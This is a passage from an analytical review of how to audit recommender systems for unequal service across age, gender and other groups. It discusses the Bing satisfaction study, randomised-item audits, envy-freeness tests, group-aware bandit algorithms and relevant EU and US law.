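Hardly anyone has tested this directly. Doing so would mean running the survey comparison that Milli and colleagues describe within each group, and checking whether a click or a long view predicts a yes in the survey equally well in every group. Most available studies either measure behaviour by group but not satisfaction, or measure satisfaction without separating the groups.

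*An analytical and experimental study of the energy transition discourse on YouTube* (2025) is of the first kind. Among viewers aged 25 to 34, 40% watched the promoted videos to the end, compared with fewer than 20% of those over 54. If both groups enjoyed the videos equally, a system that treated completion as a measure of satisfaction would wrongly rate older viewers as less than half as satisfied. But older viewers may have liked the videos less, and the study's data can't establish which is true. In web search, *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* found that the reading time that indicates satisfaction depends on a page's topic, length and difficulty. It may well depend on the reader's age too.

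Video length similarly distorts viewing time as a measure of interest, according to *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), because people spend longer on long videos whether or not they are interested. If one group watches mostly short clips, its viewing times will look like weak interest unless the system corrects for length. Existing corrections adjust for the video but not for differences in how people watch.

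*The Broken Rung* (2024), a study of applications inside a company, shows that job applications can be just as hard to interpret. Among employees who had applied for at least one job in a given quarter, women were 17.9% less likely than men to apply for promotions. The effort of applying can't explain much of this, since the online form takes less than five minutes and women were no less likely than men to apply for sideways moves. A recommender trained on applications will underestimate women's interest if they want promotions as much as men do but hold back for some other reason, though the signal is accurate if they want promotions less. Application records alone can't distinguish these cases, because in Bied and colleagues' model the threshold for applying can differ between people.

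The nearest thing to direct evidence is a small literature on films. *Towards Evaluating User Profiling Methods Based on Explicit Ratings on Item Features* (2019) asked people which genres, actors and directors they liked, then inferred the same preferences from their favourite films. The stated and inferred preferences had little in common, especially for actors and directors. The inferred profiles often included one man whom participants hadn't chosen, probably because he had cameo roles in all the Marvel films. The mismatch differed between men and women, which suggests that the quality of inference can vary by gender. But most participants were under 30, and platforms rely on clicks and viewing times rather than lists of favourite films.

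Platforms have survey data that could answer the question. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video service that asks viewers whether they are satisfied with the video they are watching. The answers correlate strongly with behaviour such as likes and viewing time. That is encouraging for behavioural signals in general, but a correlation that is strong across all users could still be weak in a group that makes up 5% of them.

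Surveys also measure some people better than others, because some users rarely answer. *USM* (2024), another system for short videos, predicts each person's chance of responding and weights answers by the inverse, so a reply from someone who answers one survey in fifty counts fifty times. This works if, among users with similar data, those who reply resemble those who don't. If dissatisfied older users ignore surveys while satisfied ones answer, and nothing else in the data distinguishes them, the weighted results will overstate the older group's satisfaction.

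Researchers outside the companies could run the test on a smaller scale. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, participants had one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. They recruited only young adults, but repeating the exercise with people of different ages would show whether the gap is wider in some groups. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news platform built for research that could follow people for longer. It regularly surveys readers about their experience and demographics, and records their clicks. The surveys also reach readers who seldom click,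 and a system trained on clicks cannot learn how satisfied those readers are.

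## How an audit can separate worse service from different behaviour

When two groups click at different rates, the system may be serving one of them worse, or the groups may want different things and react differently to what they get. Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, tried to separate these explanations for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Unlike recommendation, web search has users say what they are looking for, but the auditor's problem is the same. The study is a rare case of a large company publishing an audit of how well it serves different groups.

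### The raw gap at Bing

The data covered 32 million views of a results page by 4 million US users over two weeks in February 2016. Users stated their age and gender when they registered. Those aged 55 to 74 made up 45% of the sample, those aged 35 to 54 made up 41%, and under-18s made up less than 1%.

Mehrotra and colleagues used four measures of satisfaction:

- page clicks, the number of clicks on a results page;
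- successful clicks, which count only if the user stays on the page for more than 30 seconds;
- the reformulation rate, which is how often people rephrase a query and try again;
- graded utility, a model's estimate of satisfaction from the outcome of a search and the effort it took.

Older users looked more satisfied on all four measures. For successful clicks, the youngest group scored 0 and the oldest 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the lowest group average and 1 the highest (apparently from the matched comparison described below). A score of 0 doesn't mean that young users had no successful clicks, and the scale doesn't show how large the gap was in actual clicks. Men and women scored about the same.

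The raw gap could have several causes other than worse service. About 30% of older users but only 13% of younger ones typed navigational queries, which are searches for a particular site and are usually easy to answer. Younger users were more likely to type rare queries. Reading speed could also matter, because a slow reader may spend more than 30 seconds on a useless page, which then counts as a success.

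### Comparing identical searches

The first method, context matching, compares searches that are as similar as possible. Mehrotra and colleagues filtered the data in four steps:

1. They kept only navigational queries, whose purpose is relatively clear.
2. They kept queries with at least ten page views from every demographic group.
3. For each query, they found the result on which most successful searches ended, and dropped searches that didn't end there.
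4. They kept only page views with the same first eight results.

The remaining data contained 1.2 million page views and 19,000 queries. Age groups differed much less than in the raw data, and there was still no visible difference between men and women. The researchers concluded that the raw trend was unlikely to reflect real differences in satisfaction.

Matching also removes much of the evidence of worse service. Matched users all saw the same results and ended on the same page for more than 30 seconds, so failed searches are excluded. If young people gave up more often, this comparison wouldn't show it. If Bing gave poor results for queries typed mostly by young people, comparing only shared queries would hide that too. Context matching is a good test of whether age groups behave differently when the engine serves them equally well, but a weak test of whether it does.

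### Modelling the difficulty of a query

The second method uses a random sample of 1.4 million page views, including hard and rare queries. For each measure of satisfaction, Mehrotra and colleagues fitted a multilevel model:

expected value = f⁻¹( α(age, gender, topic) + β(age, gender, topic) × difficulty )

Each combination of age group, gender and topic has its own starting level, α, and its own slope, β, for how satisfaction changes as queries get harder. The function f adapts the formula to the type of measure, such as a count or a rate. A second level of the model links combinations that share an age group, a gender or a topic, so that estimates for those with little data also use data from the others.

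A difficulty score based on raw behaviour would reintroduce the age differences. The researchers therefore ranked each group's queries by graded utility and averaged each query's percentile position across the groups. In the fitted model, older users did slightly better on all four measures, especially for hard queries, and gender had little effect.

The difficulty score can miss differences between age groups. The full dataset has only two page views per query on average, so many queries must come from a single age group, and their difficulty is ranked only within that group's own list. If young people's queries are harder overall, the ranks won't reflect it, and the extra difficulty will look like an effect of age.

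### Comparing pairs of searches

The third method estimates differences in satisfaction directly. Mehrotra and colleagues took about 62,000 queries and drew random pairs of page views for the same query, 2.7 billion in total. They then labelled one search in each pair as more satisfying, using the first of these rules that applied:

1. One user rephrased the query and the other didn't.
2. Graded utility, which runs from −1 to 1, differed by more than 0.4.
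3. One user had at least three more successful clicks.
4. Graded utility differed by more than 0.2, and the same user had at least two more successful clicks.

Pairs that met none of these conditions got no label. The researchers used the multilevel model to estimate the largest effect that demographic differences in behaviour could have, and set the thresholds at 2.5 times that effect. They then modelled the chance that one user was more satisfied than the other, given both users' ages and genders.

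The estimated chances ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, with older users slightly ahead. The paper reports that gender had little effect, but the model put men aged 55 to 74 ahead of women of the same age in 54% of pairs, a gap as large as some between age groups.

The thresholds don't fully remove differences in behaviour. Suppose older people score 0.05 higher on graded utility purely out of habit, which sets the threshold at 0.125, and the difference between two random users has a standard deviation of 0.5. The older user will score higher by more than the threshold in 44% of pairs, and the younger user in 36%. Older users will therefore be labelled more satisfied in 55% of the labelled pairs, even though both groups are equally satisfied. This is about the size of the effect at Bing. The rule about rephrasing has no threshold, so a difference between groups in the habit of rephrasing directly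 affects the result.

Mehrotra and colleagues also ran the pairwise test on a competing search engine, using only click data from 2011, and older users came out slightly ahead there too. They argue that two separately built engines are unlikely to favour the same group, so the cause is probably a difference between the groups that their models leave out. They therefore don't claim to have found a difference in satisfaction. Their argument is plausible, although engines that learn from similar click data could share a flaw.

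### The users the audit dropped

To check the stated ages and genders, the researchers predicted both from each person's search history and discarded anyone whose prediction didn't match. This removes false entries, but it also removes people such as a 60-year-old who searches like a 25-year-old. The remaining members of each group are more typical than the group as a whole, which probably exaggerates differences in behaviour between groups.

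Excluding users whose behaviour doesn't seem to match their stated age may hide poor service, because people who are unusual for their group, like the women who enjoy science in Yao and Huang's simulation, tend to be the worst served. A safer check would compare stated age with another record, such as a subscription account, and report the results with and without the mismatched users.

### Showing a few items at random

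The logs contain no reactions to items that the system never showed. Dong, Jin and colleagues prove in *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels* (2024) that these missing reactions can make a fair system and an unfair one look identical. In their example, the system shows each of two groups 100 items, and users like all of them. It leaves 100,000 other recommendations per group unshown. If nobody would have liked any of those, the system has found everything each group likes. If one group would have liked 100 of them, the system has found only half of what that group likes. The logs are the same in both cases. Predicting the missing reactions with a model doesn't help, because two models can make the same predictions for every item shown and different predictions for the rest.

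The researchers, who work at TikTok and its owner ByteDance, propose showing random items in a small share of requests, typically fewer than one in a thousand. By Bayes' rule,

P(shown | liked, group g) = P(liked, group g | shown) ÷ P(liked, group g) × P(shown)

The normal logs give the first term on the right and the random items give the second. The last term is the same for every group, so it cancels when an auditor compares groups. If each group's share of normal views equals its share of random views, the auditor can compare groups by dividing each group's like rate in the normal feed by its like rate for random items. The numbers in the table are invented.

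| | Younger viewers | Older viewers, case A | Older viewers, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like rate in the normal feed | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Like rate for random videos | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The normal feed looks the same in cases A and B. In case A, the system is equally good at finding videos that older and younger viewers like, but older viewers like fewer videos or press the button less often. In case B, it is half as good at finding them for older viewers.

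The ratio also removes one kind of measurement error. If older viewers press "like" on only half of the videos they enjoy, regardless of the kind of video, both of their rates halve and the ratio stays the same. The error doesn't cancel if that share varies between kinds of video, or if a signal can be positive for a video the viewer didn't enjoy. In the TikTok data, finishing a video counts as a positive reaction, which favours short videos.

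However, two groups can be served equally well and still have different ratios. Suppose the system has ten slots and 1,000 videos, of which one group enjoys 50 and another enjoys 10. If each group gets ten videos that it enjoys, neither has a shortfall. But the system has shown the first group a fifth of what it likes and the second group everything it likes, so their ratios differ by a factor of five.

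The method assumes that people react to a random item as they would to the same item in a normal feed. It detects losses at the retrieval stage only if the random items come from the whole catalogue. It also needs a lot of data when people like few random items. If a group likes one random video in 10,000, 150,000 random views will yield about 15 likes, and the margin of error will be roughly half the like rate.

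TikTok has released 2.1 million rows of normal recommendations and 300,000 random ones, from Japan in April and May 2024. But the only demographic field records whether the video's creator was aged 18 to 24, so outsiders can't use the data to compare demographic groups of viewers.

### Whether users would prefer someone else's list

Another approach avoids comparing the utility of different people. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, call a system envy-free if no user would be better off with the recommendations that another user gets. With a small tolerance ε, the condition for every pair of users m and n is

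utility to m of n's recommendations ≤ utility to m of m's own recommendations + ε

An audit can test whether anyone would be better off with another person's recommendations. Each comparison stays within one person, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that two groups' utilities lie on the same scale. Groups can receive different lists, and one can be better off than the other, as long as nobody would gain by swapping. This condition holds if everyone gets the best possible list for their own preferences.

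Equalising utility across users can create envy. In simulations based on Last.fm and MovieLens, Do and colleagues added a penalty for unequal utility. Total utility fell by 10% on the music data and 5% on the film data, and 61% of the music listeners would have been noticeably better off with another user's list.

Testing for envy requires an experiment. For each sampled user, the auditor picks a set of other users. Each time the sampled user needs a recommendation, the auditor shows either the normal one or the one that another user's settings would have produced in the same situation. An algorithm tracks the average reaction to each source, with a margin of error. It reports envy once another user's recommendations are clearly better than the sampled user's own, and drops another user from the comparison once their recommendations are clearly not better by more than ε. When no other users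 are left, it reports no envy. It returns to the normal recommendations whenever the sampled user's running average risks falling too far below its usual level.

Comparing every user with every other would take too long on a large platform, so Do and colleagues only try to certify that at least 90% of users would gain noticeably from at most 10% of other people's lists. With 95% confidence, this requires sampling 41 users and 75 alternative lists for each, however many users the platform has.

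Allowing 10% of users to be envious is a problem when the question is about minorities, because a group that makes up 8% of users could consist entirely of envious people and the system could still pass. Do and colleagues extend the definition to groups only when a group's members share the same preferences and recommendations, and do not resolve the general case. A simple remedy would be to sample 41 people from each group and certify the groups separately.

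The test also takes a long time for each person. The theoretical limit on its length grows with the sum of 1 ÷ gap² over the alternative lists, where the gap measures how easily the test can tell a list from the user's own. If all 75 lists are about as good as the user's own and ε is 0.05, that sum is 30,000, before logarithmic factors. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would need about five months to watch 30,000. The method assumes that tastes and the recommender stay roughly constant during the test, which seems unlikely over five months.

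A system that gives everyone the same list is always envy-free. Do and colleagues found no envy when their simulated model was so simple that it recommended the same popular items to everyone, but envy appeared when they made the model slightly more flexible. The job site that shows everyone job A would also pass, despite group 0's shortfall.

### What group averages hide

The easiest design is to compute a ranking score such as nDCG separately for each group, as the offline audits of films and music did. This measures differences in how well the system predicts recorded reactions. It assumes that people don't want the items they haven't reacted to, that a reaction means the same thing in every group, and that each group is large enough for a stable average.

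Researchers then have to turn the groups' scores into a measure of fairness, and the result can depend on which measure they choose. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, tested four language models as recommenders of films, jobs and music, each with and without users' demographic details in the prompt. For jobs, Llama with demographic details was the fairest of the eight set-ups by standard deviation in nDCG across users, but the least fair by the Gini index, which measures inequality relative to the average. Llama was also the least accurate, with an average nDCG of 0.012, and its standard deviation was small because almost everyone's score was close to zero.

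The study's main finding is that group averages can hide large differences between individuals. On the film data, the most accurate model had a Gini index (where 0 means all scores are equal) of 0.13 across groups defined by age, gender and occupation, but 0.71 across individual users. No measure of fairness to individuals consistently ranked the systems in the same order as a measure of fairness to groups.

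Much of the inequality between individuals may be luck. Only 38% of users went on to like at least one film that the most accurate model recommended. Even if every user had the same 38% chance of such a hit, and all hits counted equally, the Gini index would be 0.62. One list of ten films is weak evidence of how well the system serves a person, so an auditor needs many lists per person to compare individuals.

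The study also found that gaps grew as the researchers divided users by more attributes at once. These finer divisions matter because a system can serve older women badly even if its averages for women and for older people look fine. But they also produce tiny groups. In the job data, the 36 combinations of attributes had a median of seven users, and some had only one. Averages over so few people vary a lot by chance, so some gaps would grow even if the system treated everyone alike.

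*Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) addresses another problem with measures of individual fairness, which usually means treating similar people similarly. Most existing measures compare accuracy across users without considering whether the users are similar. One measure does consider similarity, but it checks only whether similar users get similar items, so it counts two different lists as unfair even when both people like what they get.

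The 2026 paper proposes a measure that combines the two. It averages, over pairs of users,

similarity of the two users × difference in the accuracy of their recommendations

This measure is closer to the definition, but a poor system can still score well on it. Of seven recommenders tested on a video dataset, the one with the lowest nDCG (0.009, against 0.038 for the best) got the fairest score. The measure also calculates similarity between users from their recorded behaviour. If a job site has steered a woman away from engineering for years, her record will look unlike that of a man with the same interests, and the measure will give less weight to any difference in how well the site serves them.

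Rampisela (2025) notes in the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that researchers often adopt fairness measures without knowing which recommendations would produce the best or worst score. Some measures can't be computed in certain cases because they divide by zero. Publishing each group's average score and its margin of error avoids most of these problems.

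### Gaps within categories

The average quality of recommendations can be the same for two groups even when each group is served worse on a different kind of item. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, simulated a job site with 8,000 users and 300 vacancies. Men and women had the same true interests, but the training data left out some of the women's interest in managerial jobs and some of the men's interest in administrative ones. The more of these interests were missing, the worse the site served women on managerial jobs and men on administrative jobs. The overall gap between men and women stayed close to zero because the two effects cancelled out.

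The table uses invented figures to show how this can happen. Each user's score is the prominence that the list gives to jobs the user wants, divided by the most prominence it could give them. The category scores add up to the total.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial jobs | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Administrative jobs | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A gap within a category doesn't always mean worse service. If managerial jobs make up half of what men want and a third of what women want, even perfect lists will normally give men a higher managerial score. Taturyan and colleagues describe a variant that compares only users who want something in the category, and measures their lists against the best possible lists for that category.

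This variant requires a good record of what each person wants. In the simulation, the researchers could check the rankings against true interests. A real auditor would probably use data with the same interests missing, so the comparison would leave out women who wanted managerial jobs but never had the chance to show it.

### What platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, including risks to fundamental rights. According to the European Ombudsman, they must also undergo a yearly independent audit and publish both the risk assessment and audit reports. The audits check compliance with the law, not whether recommendations work equally well for every group. Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* describes the first EU overview of these risks.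 It mentions recommenders that show too little content from certain groups, which harms the people who make that content.

Outside researchers have also concentrated on the people being ranked. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) examines how LinkedIn ranks job candidates for recruiters, so the people at risk are the candidates. No large platform seems to have recently published a comparison of how well its recommendations serve users of different ages, genders or ethnicities.

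### An order for an audit

A platform that wanted to run such an audit could take the following steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. Define the groups and count their members. The auditor should keep people whose behaviour is unusual for their group and report how many users each comparison includes. This establishes whom the results describe and how large a gap must be before the audit can detect it.

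2. Compute the raw gap on several signals, with margins of error, for each group and each category of item. This establishes whether recorded outcomes differ, but not why. A gap of zero doesn't clear the system either, since on the two-job site both groups click and apply at the same rates.

3. Show a small share of random items and compare the groups' reactions to those items alone. Everyone's random items come from the same pool, so any difference beyond chance comes from the users. It may reflect different tastes or different habits of clicking, and this step can't tell which.

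4. Divide each group's rate of positive reactions in the normal feed by its rate for random items. If one group's ratio is lower, the system finds a smaller share of the items that this group reacts to. Before blaming the ranking, the auditor should check whether the group simply likes more of the catalogue.

5. Ask a sample from each group whether they valued particular items, including random ones, and which of two items they would rather have seen. This establishes whether a click or an application is equally good evidence of preference in each group. It is also the first step that could expose the two-job site, because members of group 0 would say that they preferred job B. People who don't answer surveys remain a gap in the evidence.

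6. Show randomly chosen members of each group alternative lists, and use the survey answers to compare them with the normal ones. The alternatives should include other users' lists and lists that nobody currently gets, such as rankings with more weight on applications. If a group is better off with an alternative, its shortfall is at least as large as the improvement. The true shortfall may be larger, because nobody can test every possible list.

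7. Change one stage of the system at a time and repeat the comparison. If new weights help a group, the weighting step was at fault. If new weights help only after engineers retrieve more candidates, the better items were never reaching the ranking models. Running each change for all groups also shows whether a gain for one group comes at another's expense.

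## Whether the recommender should use group membership

The simplest repair for the two-jobs site is to rank with group 0's own weights whenever a member of group 0 visits. The site would then need to know each visitor's group when it ranks jobs, not just during an audit. Demographic parity allows the use of group membership but rules out this repair because the two groups would see different jobs. If different lists are acceptable, the choice depends on how much knowing a visitor's group improves the recommendations and who is harmed when it misleads.

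### The cost of knowing nothing about the user

*Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) makes the formal case for using group membership. In its model, users arrive one at a time. The platform shows each user a list of K items and learns only their ratings of those items. The value of a list is the sum of its ratings.

The measure of failure is regret, the total utility lost so far against a benchmark, such as the best list for each group. If regret grows more and more slowly, the system is learning, but if it grows by a constant amount at every visit, the system is making a mistake that more data will not correct.

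In their paper, a group-blind policy chooses its list without any information about the current user. It takes only a few lines to prove that such a policy never stops losing. Let B be the average utility of the list that is best for the population as a whole. The policy doesn't know who has arrived, so no list it shows can average more than B. Now take a group that makes up a share p of users, and suppose that the population's best list gives its members d less, on average, than their own best list would. A policy that showed this group its own best list and everybody else the population's would average B + p × d. After T visits, the group-blind policy's regret is therefore at least

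T × p × d

On the two-jobs site, p is 0.2 and d is 0.10, so the loss is 0.02 per visit.

In Ling and Ziani's example, one group has two thirds of users and the other has one third. Suppose each list has ten items and every liked item is worth 1. Everyone likes the same seven items, only the majority likes another three, and only the minority likes a further three. The best single list contains the seven common items and the majority's three, and is worth 7 + 3 × 2/3 = 9 per visit on average. If the system used group membership, it could give everyone a list worth 10. The average loss of 1 per visit falls entirely on the minority, whose members get 7 while majority members get 10.

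### Learning what overlapping groups want

People belong to several groups at once, and each combination may have tastes of its own. Eight groups can produce 256 combinations. Ling and Ziani's three group-aware algorithms all build on the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which scores an item by

average rating so far + V × √(2 ln t ÷ N)

where V is the highest possible rating, t is the number of visits so far and N is how often the system has shown the item. The second part is large for items the system has rarely shown, so it gives them a fair trial. The algorithms differ in whose ratings they average. Take a reader who belongs to a mystery club and a history club:

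- Intersection-Fitting learns separately for each exact combination, so this reader's list depends only on ratings from people in those two clubs and no others.
- Inner-Outer keeps one set of averages for each club and one for all users. It draws up a list from each set that applies to the reader and shows the list with the highest average score.
- Group-Item uses the same kind of averages but scores each book by its best result in any set that applies, so one list can mix mysteries and histories.

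Only Intersection-Fitting comes with a guarantee that the loss per visit shrinks towards zero for every combination.

Rare groups are slow to learn about under any algorithm. Ling and Ziani prove that there is always some set of preferences for which a group's regret is at least

V ÷ (16e) × √(p × T)

where e is about 2.718. The group makes p × T visits, so the minimum loss per visit falls with the square root of that number. It is about seven times higher for a group that makes 1% of visits than for one that makes half of them. The minimum is tiny, though. Over a million visits, the smaller group makes 10,000 and must lose at least 2.3 times the top rating in total. The guarantee for Intersection-Fitting, with 15 items, one slot and a group that overlaps with no other, allows a loss of about 8,400 times the top rating. The theory leaves nearly everything open between those figures.

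Ling and Ziani ran simulations based on eight Goodreads book clubs and nine game themes from the ratings site BoardGameGeek. The table gives the average regret for each combination of groups, meaning how many rating points the recommended lists fell short of the best list for that combination. The Goodreads runs lasted 200,000 visits and the BoardGameGeek runs lasted 10 million, so regrets are comparable only within a row.

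| | Group-blind | Intersection-Fitting | Inner-Outer | Group-Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads, 15 books, lists of 5 | 2,250 | 615 | 1,097 | 13 |
| Goodreads, 72 books, lists of 5 | 3,940 | 2,742 | 621 | 133 |
| BoardGameGeek, 15 games, lists of 5 | 212,756 | 33,921 | 79,981 | 74,248 |
| BoardGameGeek, 72 games, lists of 5 | 1,340,603 | 318,379 | 637,991 | 624,957 |
| BoardGameGeek, 72 games, 1 slot | 306,411 | 236,752 | 317,283 | 317,283 |

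Pooling ratings across a whole club worked very well on Goodreads. This was to be expected because, although the club memberships are real, Ling and Ziani constructed the tastes, giving a reader in two clubs the average of the two clubs' tastes. Inner-Outer did less well with 15 books because it has to adopt one club's whole list. With 72 books, learning separately for each combination of clubs was so slow that Inner-Outer did better.

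On BoardGameGeek, the taste of a combination of groups for a game is the average rating its members gave. Pooling did much worse than learning about each combination separately, and with 72 games and one slot, it did worse than ignoring groups. An example from the paper shows how this happens. Suppose 80% of users belong only to group A and love item x, while 10% belong to both A and B, get nothing from x and would enjoy item y. Group A's average for x stays high because most of its members love it, so the system keeps showing x to people in both groups indefinitely.

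The BoardGameGeek runs probably make separate learning look better than it is. If only one person in a rare combination rated a game, the simulation treats that rating as the combination's true taste, so some of the differences between combinations are due to chance. The runs also lasted fifty times as long as the Goodreads ones, which gave the separate learners time to catch up.

### What a user's history already supplies

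Ling and Ziani's group-blind policy uses far less information about users than a real recommender that ignores gender and age, because the real one still has data on what each user has clicked, watched or bought. Their proof doesn't apply to such a recommender, since its lists depend on the user.

The experiments don't test demographics either. Their groups include book clubs, which people join because of their tastes. On BoardGameGeek, a user counts as a member of a theme if they rated at least five games in it and those games make up at least 20% of their ratings. Theme membership summarises a user's past behaviour, so the simulations show how much it helps to know a little of a user's history rather than none. Ling and Ziani also removed the games that nearly everybody likes, which increases the benefit of telling users apart.

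The argument can even be made against group-based lists. Members of a group differ, so a system that uses only a user's group membership loses a constant amount per visit compared with one that uses the individual's preferences. Ling and Ziani acknowledge this loss, which is zero in their simulations only because everyone in a combination has the same expected ratings.

Haupt's model of noisy preference measurement gives a rough idea of how much knowing a user's gender helps when the system already has their history. Suppose again that 30% of women and 10% of men belong to the minority type, and that the noise in the system's signal, k, is 0.5. If the system ignores gender, it gives women an average utility of 0.85 and men 0.92. If it knows each user's gender, it can set different cut-offs for women and men, which raises the averages to 0.86 and 0.93. Halving the noise instead would raise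 them to 0.98 and 0.99, and knowing gender as well would then add only about 0.001. With no signal at all, knowing gender doesn't help here, because most women and most men want the majority's item.

Histories also contain some demographic information. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, a 2018 paper, predicted users' age brackets from an ordinary recommender's representations of them. The predictions were right for 44.9% of users, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the most common bracket.

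The case for using demographics is stronger for people with little history. *A hierarchy tree data structure for behavior-based user segment representation* (2025) notes that methods which need a long record underserve new and infrequent users, and it uses attributes to apply what the system has learned from active users to them. Ling and Ziani similarly suggest, as future work, starting from group tastes until the system has enough data on the exact combination. This use of group data is the easiest to defend because the label matters less as the evidence grows.

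### When group data makes predictions worse

It seems that extra information could only help. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, show that it can hurt whole groups, though their evidence comes from medical prediction. They propose two tests for any model that uses group attributes. It passes the first, rationality, if every group's predictions are at least as accurate as those of a generic model trained without the attributes. It passes the second, envy-freeness, if no group would get more accurate predictions by claiming to be another group. (Do and colleagues apply the same idea to individual users' lists.)

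In one case, the researchers screened 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea. Adding sex and age group to the model cut the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Only 49 of the patients were men under 30, so the increase for that group amounts to one or two more errors, although the researchers report the same effects on test data.

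An invented example from the paper shows how such harm can arise. Out of 101 patients, 25 young men and 25 old women have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 old men don't. A generic model that predicts nobody is ill makes 50 errors. The best model with one adjustment for sex and another for age predicts illness for everybody except old men. It makes 24 errors, but all are for young women, for whom the generic model was always right. This happens because the model can't represent an effect of age that depends on sex. A recommender with one adjustment for women and one for older users could fail older women in the same way.

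Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the standard method significantly raised the error of at least one group in four of six clinical datasets. Their results are not all consistent, since they list six gains and four losses for the apnoea data, which has only six groups. How the harm arises is therefore better established than how often it does.

Training a separate model for each group avoids this mistake but leaves less data for each model. Among patients with kidney injury, a separate model cut the error for Black men by 15.6 percentage points, whereas a simple adjustment for race raised it by 2.7. In another dataset, separate models raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by about 10 points. The safest remedy is to use the generic model for any group that fails the first test.

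That remedy depends on spotting the failure. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculate how much data this takes for yes-or-no predictions. If there are k attributes with two values each, and so 2ᵏ groups of equal size, each group needs at least

ln(1 + 4 × 2ᵏ × (1 − 2v)²) ÷ ln(1 + ε²)

members. With fewer, no test can reliably distinguish a model that helps every group by at least ε from one that fails to help some group. Here v is the error rate that the auditor will accept in the test itself. With two attributes, an ε of one percentage point and a test that may be wrong a quarter of the time, each group needs about 16,000 people. With ten attributes, each needs about 69,000, or 71 million people in all. A big platform can easily meet the first requirement, and its many observations of each user help, but very few could meet the second.

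### Atypical members and wrong labels

A model can pass both tests and still serve some members of a group worse. The table splits the results of Haupt's model at k = 0.5 by type as well as gender.

| | Gender ignored | Gender used |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| All men | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Women of the minority type | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Men of the minority type | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Both genders gain on average, but men with the less common taste lose a quarter of their utility. The system gives men a low prior probability of having that taste, so it needs stronger evidence to infer it. The gap between women's and men's averages hardly changes, so an audit by gender alone would show only a small improvement for both.

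A recommender can stereotype users even if it ignores demographics, because it learns mostly from what the majority does and can pull people towards the average. *Break Out of a Pigeonhole* (Ahn and Lin, 2023) found that widely used film recommendation algorithms tended to treat people as typical members of a group, and that simpler algorithms did this more. The stereotyping disproportionately harmed users with atypical tastes, women and older people.

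Group labels can also be wrong or missing. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, people who know nothing about themselves except their group maximise their expected accuracy by reporting it truthfully. But in Haupt's model, a man of the minority type would raise his utility from 0.46 to 0.72 by registering as a woman, even though men as a whole would lose by doing so.

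Honest errors in gender labels also do damage. If the system trusted its labels completely and about a fifth of women's were wrong at random, women would be no better off on average than if it ignored gender. Filling in missing labels by guessing gender from a user's history can help only if the recommender was making poor use of that history, because the guess adds no new information.

### The law on serving users and on checking for bias

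*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits processing data that reveal ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. The exception that best fits a recommender is the user's explicit consent for a specified purpose, so a music service would normally have to ask listeners before using their ethnicity to rank songs. Article 9 doesn't cover gender or age, but the GDPR's general rules still apply to ranking with them.

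*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, adds Article 4a to the EU's AI Act. The article gives developers of AI systems, and organisations that use them, a legal basis to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The earlier permission covered only developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

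Article 4a allows an organisation to use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. Nobody else may have access to the sensitive data, and the organisation must delete it once it has corrected the bias. For the newly covered cases, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Unequal job recommendations could plausibly meet that condition, but it is less clear that slightly worse music recommendations for one ethnic group would. Article 4a doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias in such systems.

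Article 4a is a poor basis for serving users because it requires the data to be deleted, and a recommender that looked up ethnicity at every visit would have to keep it. Separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

In the United States, the most relevant legal limit on job recommendations is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employment agencies from classifying people or referring them for jobs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear whether a job site's ranking counts as a referral by an agency, but a site that used different weights for women and men would raise that question. Comparing outcomes by sex afterwards is much less of a problem under this rule, because it doesn't refer anyone for a job.

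Some fixes need group membership during training but not when the system ranks items. One is Yao and Huang's penalty on unequal errors. Another is repeating the data of under-represented users in training, which Ahn and Lin found reduced stereotyping and improved recommendations. Under Article 4a, a platform could in principle use ethnicity data this way and then delete it.

Neither repair would help the two-jobs site, because its two groups click and apply alike and nothing in the training data distinguishes them. But the site could ask visitors whether they are browsing or hoping to apply. It could then choose suitable weights without demographic data, which would also help people whose priorities are unusual for their group.

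## Which gaps should be closed, and at whose cost

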